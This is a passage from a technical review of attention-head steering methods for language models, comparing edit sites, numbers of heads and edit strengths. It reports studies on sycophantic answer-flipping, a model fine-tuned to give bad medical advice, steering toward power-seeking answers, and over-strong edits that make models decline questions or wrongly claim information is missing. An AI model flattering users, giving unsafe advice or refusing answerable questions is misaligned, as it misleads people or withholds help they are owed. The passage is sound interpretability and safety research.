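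Similar heads develop in separate models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models and tracked the heads that attend to the previous token. At every model size, these heads appeared around training step 1,000, but their positions in the model varied considerably more than their timing.

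Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting weights. For each head, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable. This is inconvenient for editing because ITI's best head in LLaMA-7B was in a middle layer (14 of 32). However, the models had at most 124 million parameters, and two heads can attend to the same tokens while copying different information from them.

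Comparing heads by number can therefore make two models look more different than they are. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that the retrieval scores of heads in a base model and in its further-trained versions had correlations above 0.8, while correlations between model families were below 0.1. The paper attributes the low correlation between families to different pretraining, but arbitrary numbering alone could produce it, even if both families had equally good retrieval heads.

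### From a base model to its chat version

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the chat version keeps the same head numbering and the same coordinates for head outputs. Training could change what a head does, but there is no reason to expect it to make two heads swap roles. The same head number can therefore refer to a head with the same role in both models.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They looked for the heads that determine whether a model follows a fact it has learned or a contradictory claim in the prompt. Eight or nine of the ten highest-ranked heads were the same in both versions of each model (Jaccard similarities of 0.67 to 0.82). They infer that steering tools built on base models should transfer to their tuned versions, but they didn't test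 this.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also found large overlaps between base and instruct versions of three models for one class of task-related heads, though the base models usually had fewer of them. The same heads can differ in strength between the two versions. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the ten strongest early heads in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads by their strength in the instruct version exaggerates this difference. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase from base to instruct was about a third.

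Gupta and colleagues tested whether patching heads found in one model could correct errors in another. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading cues, and the resulting models began to follow such cues in chat format. In these models, they then patched the same eight heads they had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned separately from the same base. This corrected 54% to 73% of the cue-induced errors, while patching random heads corrected at most 3%. When the fine-tuning examples were all code, patching the eight heads still corrected 37% to 58%.

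The eight heads were therefore useful in models where nobody had searched for them. But patching gives each head the output that the same model computes on the same question without the cue. A fixed offset taken from Meta's model might not work as well, because it also depends on the useful direction at each head having stayed the same.

Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into tuned models, which barely changed how often the models followed the cues. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the behavior mainly through other weights. A head can therefore be a good place to edit even if fine-tuning hardly changed it.

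In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that components located in a model's current weights can be a poor guide to future weight updates. This warning applies more to methods that locate heads and then retrain their weights, such as supervised pinpoint tuning, than to offsets, which don't change the weights.

### Copying 17 heads' outputs to repair a model

The exploratory work on personality traits also tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. For each question, the researcher ran the fine-tuned model and the original side by side and copied the outputs of selected heads from the original into the fine-tuned model. To choose the heads, the researcher searched 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks, adding one component at a time and keeping those that made safe answers more likely without hurting performance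 on science questions too much. The final selection was 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

Another language model then judged the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which setup had produced them.

| Setup | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 copied heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

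On a multiple-choice test, copying the 17 heads raised the preference for safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But the random components came from the whole model, so choosing the right layers could explain some of the advantage. Copying the selected heads also shifted the science score by 4.3 logits, which suggests the effects weren't confined to medical advice.

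The fine-tuning added a LoRA to the MLP blocks, so the 17 heads' weights should be the same in both models. Their outputs differ because the altered MLP blocks give them different inputs. The repair shows that the heads carry information that affects the advice, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuning changed the heads themselves.

The researcher concluded that the reverse doesn't work, but tested it only with a single direction computed from the difference between the two models' internal states, never by copying the bad model's head outputs into the original. Removing this direction from the bad model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15 and cut the unsafe ones from 12 to 5. Adding it to the original model lowered the safe answers from 14 to 9 but produced only 2 unsafe ones, while adding a random direction of the same size left 12 safe and produced 1 unsafe. This suggests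 that removing the direction repairs the bad model more easily than adding it corrupts the original, though 15 questions and one training run are weak evidence. The 17 heads have not been tested for the same asymmetry.

The procedure also worked on a model from a second family, a similarly fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. But it needed a new search for heads, which selected 14 components, and a looser limit on changes to the science score.

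## Heads compared with neurons, layers and the residual stream

Comparing selected heads with random ones tests the ranking of heads, not whether heads are a better place to edit than single neurons, whole layers or the residual stream. Several papers report that heads work best, but most of their comparisons also change the editing method, the number of edited values or the amount of tuning, so the better scores may be mostly due to those differences.

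### What an edit at each site can reach

A constant edit at any of these sites adds a constant vector to the residual stream. The sites differ in which vectors can be added and where they enter the stream. An MLP block in Llama 2-7B first computes 11,008 numbers, called neurons, from a token's vector. It then multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by that neuron's value and adds up the results.

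| Site in Llama 2-7B | Numbers in the edit | Vectors the edit can add | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of a head output | 1 | Multiples of one fixed vector | After attention, before the MLP block |
| One MLP neuron | 1 | Multiples of one fixed vector | After the MLP block |
| One head | 128 | A 128-dimensional subspace | After attention, before the MLP block |
| All 32 heads in a layer | 4,096 | Any vector, if the output projection is invertible | After attention, before the MLP block |
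| MLP output | 4,096 | Any vector | After the MLP block |
| Residual stream | 4,096 | Any vector | Between any two blocks |

Offsets $v^h$ on a set $S$ of heads in one layer add this vector to the stream:

$$r=\sum_{h\in S}W_O^h v^h$$

Any set of head offsets is therefore equivalent to a set of residual edits, one for each edited layer. Head offsets can reproduce a residual edit $r$ only if $r$ lies in the subspace that the chosen heads can write to. This restriction disappears when $S$ contains every head in the layer.

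Some papers explicitly convert head outputs into residual-stream vectors. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) measures how a head's output changes when real audio replaces silence, multiplies the change by that head's block of $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream after attention. Once converted, the vector can be added at a layer other than the head's own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B comes from the average projected outputs of three heads, and the one for Llama-3.1-8B from a single head. In tests on separate data, adding the vectors worked best at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, several layers before the heads they came from.

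Scaling a head can't be converted in this way because it changes the stream by $W_O^h\left((s-1)\odot z_t^h\right)$, which depends on what the head gathered from the text. Rescaling the stream's coordinates afterward can't isolate the head's contribution, because the layer has already added it to everything else in the stream. Methods that scale heads, such as JoLA and Attention Head Reweighting, can therefore make changes that a constant residual edit can't.

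### What the restriction buys and costs

An offset on an attention head becomes a vector in the residual stream, where every later block reads it. A common argument against editing the stream directly therefore also applies to head offsets. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that changing the stream can affect many later computations at once and make an edit less specific, and *Don't Lose Focus* points out that a residual edit alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. Any advantage of head offsets has to come from which vector they add and at what depth.

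*Steering at the Source* (2026) offers a better reason. It finds that steering a few heads linked to writing style keeps text more coherent than steering the residual stream, and attributes this to unrelated information that accumulates in the stream. Because the stream is a sum, its mean difference between good and bad examples is also a sum:

$$\Delta x=\Delta x_0+\sum_{\ell,h}W_O^{\ell,h}\,\Delta z^{\ell,h}+\sum_{\ell}\Delta m^{\ell}$$

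Here $\Delta$ is the average on good examples minus the average on bad ones, $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $m^\ell$ is the MLP output in layer $\ell$, and the sums cover all the layers so far. A mean-difference vector for the residual stream includes every term, while editing selected heads uses only the terms from those heads.

Suppose one head's contribution differs by (0.4, 0) between true and false answers because it responds to truth, and another's differs by (0, 0.8) because the true answers are longer. The difference in the residual stream is then (0.4, 0.8), so an edit along it would push mostly toward length. Editing only the first head would push only along the first coordinate. This helps only if the ranking finds the right head, and the chosen head may respond to length as well as truth.

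A vector added to a single head may need to be much longer to have the same effect as one added to the residual stream. Llama 2-7B also has 1,024 heads to search, compared with 32 layers. Training the vector weakens the case for restricting it to a head, because a trained residual vector doesn't have to include every difference between the examples.

### Single coordinates and all heads in ITI

Li and colleagues tested whether ITI needs to select whole heads by comparing it with two alternatives. One edited all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B. The other edited the individual coordinates with the largest weights in a probe trained on all the head outputs together, choosing as many coordinates as the selected heads contain (6,144 for 48 heads). They tuned the edit strength separately for each version. The informative share below is True×Info divided by the truthful share.

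| Edit | $\alpha$ | True×Info | Truthful share | Informative share | Language-modeling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 97% | 2.16 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 95% | 2.19 |
| Selected coordinates | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 71% | 4.01 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 94% | 2.41 |

Editing selected coordinates made the model truthful most often but badly damaged it. Its loss rose from 2.16 to 4.01, roughly equivalent to going from choosing among 9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 55. Keeping only some coordinates of a head's offset also changes the offset's direction, which may explain part of the damage.

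The all-heads edit and the selected-heads edit were similar in overall size. If each head moves by $\alpha$ typical standard deviations, the total length is $5\sqrt{1024}=160$ for all heads ($\alpha=5$) and $20\sqrt{48}\approx139$ for the 48 selected heads ($\alpha=20$). Much of the all-heads edit's length probably comes from heads where the mean difference is mostly noise.

The evidence for selecting heads is weaker than the ranking in the table suggests. ITI's True×Info score varied by about five points between runs, more than its three-point lead over selected coordinates. On multiple-choice accuracy, the three edits all scored between 28.3% and 28.8%. When Wang and Veitch trained their vectors instead of computing them from averages, editing all the heads worked about as well as editing the selected ones.

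*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about single coordinates. It steers a quarter of a head's coordinates, one at a time, and finds that some help while others hurt. Steering just four helpful coordinates works better than steering the whole head. The two results are compatible because the paper chooses coordinates by their measured effect, while Li and colleagues chose them by probe weight. But picking the best four of 32 also favors coordinates that scored well by chance, which can inflate the measured benefit unless the final test uses new questions.

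### A whole layer in LoFiT

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT's selected heads with a whole layer. They trained a probe on each layer's combined head outputs, picked the layer with the most accurate probe, and trained offsets on all its heads. The scores are averages over TruthfulQA (MC1), MQuAKE and CLUTRR.

| Model | Whole layer | Random heads | LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.1% | 68.8% | 72.2% |
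| Llama 2-7B | 70.7% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2-13B | 63.7% | 70.7% | 74.2% |

This is one of the fairer comparisons of sites, because all three columns use trained offsets. The number of edited values is also the same in Gemma-7B and Llama 2-7B, where LoFiT selects as many heads as one layer has (16 and 32). In Llama 2-13B, LoFiT selects 48 heads and a layer has 40. Offsets on every head of a layer can add any vector to the residual stream, so the whole-layer baseline is equivalent to training one residual vector at a single depth. LoFiT spreads its offsets over several layers. Its lead could come from editing at several depths rather than from choosing particular heads, and random heads, which are also spread over many layers, beat the whole layer in two of the three models.

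Most of LoFiT's lead comes from TruthfulQA, where it averages 58.4% and editing the whole layer averages 43.6%. In Llama 2-13B, the whole-layer edit scored 31.5% on that test, barely above the unedited model's 29.1%. On MQuAKE the two methods score almost the same, at 73.0% and 72.7%. Yin and colleagues tested only the layer with the best probe, and probe accuracy can be a poor guide to where steering works. Editing layers worked better in other comparisons. RepE, which edits one layer, had a higher average than ITI on all three models. In Yan and Yao's work on secure code, editing a whole layer scored slightly better than editing selected heads.

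### Bias terms, MLP layers, hidden states and heads in JoLA

Before designing JoLA, Lai and colleagues compared edits to bias terms, MLP layers, hidden states and attention heads. Editing heads gave the best results, and editing several kinds of component together often made performance worse. The researchers suggest that heads encode important semantic relationships, while the other components mainly refine what is already there.

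These categories overlap more than their names suggest. Attention weights add up to one, so adding a bias $b$ to a head's values adds exactly $b$ to its output:

$$\sum_j a_{t,j}^h\left(W_V^h x_j+b\right)=z_t^h+b$$

A value bias is therefore a head offset. In some settings, BitFit, which Lai and colleagues use as their bias-tuning method, trains query, key and value biases and so also partly edits heads.

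In the main experiments, the best and worst of the trained editing methods on MMLU-Pro with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both edit heads. JoLA scored 47.0% and LoFiT 27.8%. BitFit, RED (which scales and shifts MLP outputs) and ReFT scored between 35.0% and 40.9%. The methods also train different numbers of values, from a reported 0.0002% of the model's parameters for LoFiT to 0.08% for BitFit. Because two methods that edit heads differ by 19 points, comparing methods can't establish that heads are the best site to edit.

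### Steering sycophancy at three sites

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, made similar edits at three sites in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. At each site, they trained probes to detect sycophantic answers and steered away from the direction of the probes' weights. In their test, the model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that become wrong.

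| Edit | Sycophancy rate, Gemma | Sycophancy rate, Llama | Second answer correct, Gemma | Second answer correct, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 25.0% | 53.6% | 49.3% |
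| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% | 46.9% | 39.0% |

Editing heads halved the sycophancy rate in Llama, while editing the other two sites did no better than adding random directions. The result for Gemma is much less certain. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers before the edit and 31 of 90 after it. For Llama, the same calculation gives a drop from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, too large to put down to chance.

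Probe accuracy didn't predict which site would work for steering. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP outputs, yet steering along those probes' directions did little. The choice of direction may partly explain this, since Sadeghi and Becker found that, in the residual stream, the mean difference steered truthfulness better than probe weights did. Genadi and colleagues didn't test the mean difference.

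The researchers also searched over both the number of heads and the strength of the edit, but they mostly edited MLP blocks and the residual stream one layer at a time. In Llama, editing one MLP layer raised the accuracy of second answers from 37.2% to 41.5%. Editing four lowered it to 36.0%, but the strength per layer stayed the same, so the total edit was also larger.

Genadi and colleagues suggest that heads work better because they carry information between tokens, and that steering them makes the model pay less attention to the user's objection. An offset can't reduce attention to the objection in the edited head's own layer, but it could in later layers. Comparing those layers' attention patterns before and after the edit would test this.

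### Reading the residual stream with CORAL

CORAL, by Miao and colleagues, uses the residual stream to improve multiple-choice answers, and includes ITI among its baselines. The method only reads the stream and leaves the model's internal vectors unchanged, although they call it steering. For each answer option, a small network takes one layer's residual stream, averaged over the option's tokens, and predicts how far the model's probability for that option is from the right value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. CORAL centers these predictions to sum to zero, then adds them to the probabilities.

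Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the centered corrections are −0.2, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.05. The new probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05, so the answer changes from the first option to the second.

On three models with about seven billion parameters each, CORAL beat ITI by 13 to 17 points on RACE (reading comprehension), 6 to 8 on CommonsenseQA and 4 to 5 on MMLU (broad knowledge). This doesn't show that the residual stream is a better place to edit than heads, because the two methods also differ in other ways. CORAL trains on 8,400 to 10,000 questions and corrects the final probabilities directly, while ITI's edits affect the answer only through the rest of the model.

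Miao and colleagues also tested whether a few heads contain the information that CORAL uses. They trained a separate network on each of the 960 heads in DeepSeek-7B-Chat to predict the same error in the probabilities. The best head explained 8.5% of the variance. When they added up the variance explained by every head, the top 48 heads accounted for 15.8% of the total, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. They conclude that the information is widely distributed across heads.

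If several heads carry the same information, adding up their scores counts it more than once, so the total doesn't show whether the heads hold many small pieces of information or many copies of the same piece. A linear probe on the 100 main directions of the residual stream explained 6 to 7% in later layers. The best single head did about as well, though it had the advantage of a nonlinear probe.

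### From heads to MLP neurons

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, use heads to find neurons worth editing in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their method, HONES, has three steps:

1. Replace each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and rank the heads by how much performance drops.
2. Replace the top heads (30 in LLaVA, 25 in Qwen) one at a time, and measure how much less each MLP neuron contributes directly to the correct answer.
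3. Average these losses, giving more weight to more important heads, and rank the neurons by the result.

They tested the ranking by switching off the top 1% of neurons and measuring performance on four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in them, captioning them, and matching them to text. Performance fell by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen. When the ranking used random heads instead of the selected ones, the drops were 6.9% and 11.6%. Switching off random neurons lowered performance by 2% or less. The selected heads therefore help find neurons that the models rely on.

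To steer the models, Wang and colleagues trained one scaling factor for each neuron in a subset of the top 1%. This raised the average score over the four tasks from 0.572 to 0.595 in LLaVA and from 0.626 to 0.640 in Qwen. Training factors for random neurons gave no gain, whereas training offsets on random heads gave most of LoFiT's improvement. The kind of edit could explain the difference, because scaling a neuron can only strengthen or weaken the one vector it already writes. Wang and colleagues didn't edit the selected heads, so their results don't show whether editing neurons works better than editing heads.

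### Separating the site from the method

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to varying only where the edit is made. It applies one steering method to a small Gemma model that writes test cases for programs, either before the attention output projection or at the MLP output. MLP edits worked well at moderate strengths for producing tests that run correctly. Attention edits tolerated stronger steering and gave better test coverage. However, the same strength can have different effects at the two sites, because the output projection can stretch or shrink a vector before it reaches the residual stream.

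A stricter test would train the same kind of edit at each site, with the same number of values and the same amount of tuning. It would then compare the edits at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Sadeghi and Becker matched side effects this way when comparing directions, but none of these site comparisons meets all the conditions.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues that the most expressive place to edit is the output of the whole layer, after the MLP block. Its edits there come within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. In a seven-billion-parameter model, that would be about 2.8 million parameters, more than 200 times as many as LoFiT's offsets on 96 heads. The paper edits every layer at once and acknowledges that its results don't fully separate the effect of where to intervene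 from the effect of how.

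## How many heads, how strong an edit, and what else changes

The number of heads, $K$, and the intervention strength, $\alpha$, determine the size of a head edit. The model's answers stay the same if both are low, but it starts declining questions or failing at unrelated tasks if both are high.

The combined length of ITI's shifts grows with $\alpha\sqrt{K}$, but their effect on the residual stream also depends on their directions. If four heads in one layer each add a vector of length 1, the sum has length 2 when the vectors are perpendicular and 4 when they all point the same way. Doubling $\alpha$ always doubles the size of the edit, while doubling $K$ usually increases it by 41% to 100%, so $\alpha$ and $K$ have to be chosen together.

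### ITI's sweep

Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing the number of heads, $K$, or the strength of the edit, $\alpha$, so they tried many combinations on LLaMA-7B. They used 5% of TruthfulQA's questions to find heads and directions and another 5% to compare settings, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. As the edit got stronger, True×Info rose and then fell. They chose $K=48$ and $\alpha=15$ after looking at several scores together.

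When Li and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the answers became more truthful, but the score fell at high strength because the model said "I have no comment" to more questions. They suggest that users who worry most about false answers choose a higher $\alpha$ than users who also want helpful answers.

The exact optimum is uncertain because sampling error could easily change the ranking of neighboring settings. With about 41 validation questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 8 points, and averaging over five seeds reduces this to perhaps 3 or 4. In the later comparison of directions, which used half of the questions to find heads and directions, the best strength for the mean difference was 20.

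### Measuring side effects on ordinary text

Li and colleagues also ran the edited models on web text that had nothing to do with TruthfulQA. With $p$ for the original model's next-token probabilities, $q$ for the edited model's, and $x_t$ for the token that actually comes next, they measured averages over the text of

$$\text{CE}=-\log q(x_t),\qquad \text{KL}=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is the usual language-modeling loss, and it rises when the model gets worse at predicting the text. KL divergence rises with any change in the probabilities, even one that improves the predictions.

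Suppose the original model gives two possible next words 50% each, and the edited model gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.37 whichever word comes next. The cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.11 if the text continues with the first word, and rises to 2.30 if it continues with the second.

| Model | CE without ITI | CE with ITI | KL | Gain in True×Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.16 | 2.48 | 0.40 | 13.0 points |
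| Alpaca | 2.56 | 2.92 | 0.61 | 32.6 points |
| Vicuna | 2.63 | 3.36 | 1.41 | 22.5 points |

Li and colleagues call these side effects relatively small, but that is hard to accept for Vicuna. Its loss rose as much as if it had gone from choosing among 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among 29. Alpaca gained more on True×Info with less than half the KL divergence, so a larger disturbance doesn't reliably produce a larger improvement.

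The value of $\alpha$ is a poor guide to how much an edit disturbs the model. At the same strength of 20, mean-difference directions caused more than ten times as much KL divergence in LLaMA-7B as random directions. The LLaMA-7B row above shows an even larger disturbance, although that version of ITI used a strength of 15 and only 5% of the questions.

Neither measure shows whether the model has lost a particular ability, so each ability has to be tested directly. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, but when Yin and colleagues applied it to Llama 2-7B-Chat, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 37.3%. LoFiT left the same model's MMLU accuracy nearly unchanged at 40.5%, although it raised TruthfulQA MC1 accuracy much more than ITI did (from 33.7% to 54.5%, compared with 40.0% for ITI).

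### Why trained offsets can use more heads

Adding heads to ITI brings in heads lower in the probe ranking, whose mean differences are noisier. If the offsets are trained, they can stay near zero on unhelpful heads, so extra heads should do less harm.

For LoFiT, Yin and colleagues found that accuracy on MQuAKE and CLUTRR rose with the number of edited heads, $K$, up to 10% to 20% of all heads, and then leveled off. They think smaller sets of heads have too few parameters (under about 10,000) to learn the task well. They recommend editing 3% of heads when the number of parameters must be very small, and 10% as the best balance.

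The scores below are the paper's main results for the two settings, averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B. They show how much the extra heads change performance.

| Test | 3% of heads | 10% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| MQuAKE | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| CLUTRR | 88.7% | 91.8% |

The gain is largest on CLUTRR, where random heads had done almost as well as LoFiT's. On that task the number of heads seems to matter more than which ones are used, which fits the explanation about parameters. But a larger set of heads also reaches more layers, and Yin and colleagues didn't vary the number of parameters separately from the spread across layers.

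LoFiT has no $\alpha$ to choose, but its learning rate plays a similar role. Yin and colleagues found that smaller sets of heads needed a higher learning rate. In Llama 2-7B, they used 0.01 for 3% of heads and 0.005 for 10%, presumably because each offset has to be larger when there are fewer of them. JoLA learns which gates to close, so $K$ doesn't have to be fixed in advance, though the penalty weight still influences how many gates stay open.

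### How steering can divert attention

*Don't Lose Focus* offers an explanation for some of the lost abilities. It studies edits to a head's query rather than its output. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the score of token $j$, whose key is $k_j$, by

$$\delta_j=\frac{\lambda\,r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

If every token's score changed by the same amount, the softmax would cancel the change and the attention weights would stay the same. The edit works only by raising some tokens' scores relative to others.

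Suppose a head gives the price in a math problem a score of 3 and a filler word a score of 1. If these are the only tokens, the price gets 88% of the attention. An edit that lowers the price's score by 1 and raises the filler word's score by 1 leaves each with 50%, so the head passes on much less information about the price.

A head normally concentrates on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. *Don't Lose Focus* calls these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward power-seeking answers at a strength of 4 reduced the focus tokens' share of attention by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases, where each case is one head at one generated token.

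In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. The steered model answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. At a strength of 5, the model's answers to 11 of 100 math problems wrongly stated that information was missing, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

Blocking every change in attention would also block the steering, since a query edit has no other way to act. The proposed method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), blocks only the part of the edit that moves attention between focus and tail tokens:

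1. Run the unedited model on ordinary tasks and collect the differences $\Delta k$ between the keys of focus tokens and tail tokens, separately for each head.
2. Compute $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta k\,\Delta k^{\top}]$ and find the few perpendicular directions that account for 90% of its total. Let the columns of $U$ be these directions.
3. Give each head the risk score $R=r^{\top}\Sigma r/\lVert r\rVert^2$, which is high when the steering vector lines up with those differences.
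4. In the 20% of heads with the highest risk scores, replace $r$ with $(I-UU^{\top})r$. Steer the other heads with the original vector.

For example, if a head has $r=(0.8,0.6)$ and its focus and tail keys differ only in the first number, the projection leaves $(0,0.6)$.

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a strength of 4. The ability score is the average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K.

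| Edit | True×Info | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| All heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Only the 20% highest-risk heads | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Only the other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All heads, with weaker vectors on the risky ones | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The heads that steer best also do the most damage. Per head, the risky group raised True×Info almost three times as much as the other group, but it reduced ability about seven times as much. Steering the riskiest heads also reduced ability more than steering the same number of heads that best separated the target concept.

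SKOP kept 92% of the gain in True×Info and reduced the loss of ability from 43.6 points to 10.3. The most informative control used weaker vectors with the same lengths as SKOP's, and it still lost 36.5 points of ability, so the benefit comes from removing particular directions rather than from steering less. The GSM8K part of the score uses only 100 problems, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

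SKOP also helped on longer texts. In a test that hides a fact among 16,000 tokens, the unedited model retrieved the fact 97.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

These experiments cover only query edits, and *Don't Lose Focus* leaves other edit sites to future work. ITI adds an offset to head outputs, which could divert attention only in later layers, so it's still unclear how much of ITI's damage comes from diverted attention.

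The same study compared SKOP with a version of ITI that edited every head at the strength that steered best. This version raised True×Info from 46.1 to 66.8, but GSM8K accuracy, averaged over four steering targets, fell from 75.2% to 20.6%. The result shows that accuracy on another task can fall sharply when the strength is chosen only by the target score, though it isn't a fair test of ITI with 48 heads.

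*Inherited Heads* (2026) measured where the extra attention comes from when an edit forces heads in an audio model to attend to one segment of a recording. Only 17% came from the other segments, while 42% came from the text prompt and 41% from the attention sink, a token that receives attention not needed elsewhere. An edit meant to choose between speakers therefore also took attention away from the instructions.

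### Adjusting the strength to the input

A fixed offset makes the same size of edit even when the model is already giving a good answer. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) multiplies the strength at each head by roughly one minus the probe's estimate that the text is truthful, so it changes a head less when the probe already rates that head's activation as truthful. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* changes each selected coordinate in proportion to its current value, with the largest changes to the more discriminative coordinates.

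Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, also let the model start answering without any edit. After each token, the probes on 24 selected heads estimate the probability $p$ that the answer is going wrong. If $p$ is above a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again with an edit of strength $p\alpha$, which stays on for the rest of the answer. With a threshold of 0.4 and $\alpha=60$, an estimate of 0.5 triggers an edit of strength 30, while an estimate of 0.35 triggers nothing. (These strengths aren't comparable with ITI's, because the method adds the raw probe weights.)

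They tested the parts of the method separately on Llama 2-7B-Chat.

| Version | True×Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| Fixed strength on every answer | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Fixed strength, only when triggered | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| Adaptive strength, only when triggered | 80.6% | 48.7% |
| Adaptive strength, judged from the question alone | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| Adaptive strength, without rewriting tokens | 62.1% | 35.0% |

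For written answers, whether to edit matters more than how strongly. Editing only when triggered added six points to True×Info. Varying the strength as well made no clear difference, since a drop of 1.5 points is about the size of the standard error. Without rewriting the last few tokens, the edited model scored below the unedited one.

Adaptive strength raised MC1 by almost six points. But if the probes process each candidate answer before setting the strength, true and false options receive different edits, and part of the gain may come from the probes' ability to detect the right answer.

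Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the strength of the edit. Truthfulness and the multiple-choice scores kept rising as both increased, while the share of informative answers fell. True×Info was highest at 18 heads and a strength of 60. Someone who tuned the method on multiple choice alone would therefore choose an edit too strong for written answers.

The right strength also depends on how the unedited model behaves. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ITI on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with the same automatic judges as Cheng and colleagues, but True×Info fell from 56.7% to 50.9% instead of rising. Their unedited model was truthful 94% of the time but informative only 63% of the time, compared with 67% and 99.5% in the other study, probably because the prompts differed. ITI had little room to improve truthfulness, and uninformative answers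 rose from 37% to 45%. Refusals fell from 37% to 31%, so they can't explain the increase.

IDEEA varies the direction of the edit instead of its strength. It clusters each head's outputs on true and false answers, pairs the clusters, and at each token picks the direction that best fits the head's current output. This raised True×Info on the same model to 78.5% and cut uninformative answers to 15%.

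### Choosing K and α on held-out data

A search for good settings has to measure the target behavior and the side effects together, because an edit that does nothing passes every test for side effects. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ITI to try to make Qwen3-8B follow rules such as answering in lowercase, without stating the rule in the prompt. The model followed the rules 3.2% of the time with or without the edit, compared with 95.6% when the prompt stated the rule. Its math accuracy was 83.2% with the edit and 81.4% without it, so measuring math accuracy alone would not have shown that the edit had failed.

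The following procedure uses the controls that worked best in these studies.

1. **Split the data by question.** Use one part to rank heads and compute offsets, a second to choose the settings and a third for a single final test. Different answers to the same question must stay in the same part. With 400 validation questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points.
2. **Set a limit on harm before looking at any results.** Measure truthful and informative shares separately, along with KL divergence on neutral text and at least one unrelated ability. Math word problems are a good choice because the model has to use details from the prompt. For code, the tests must also check that programs still work, since edits that made code safer also broke some of it.
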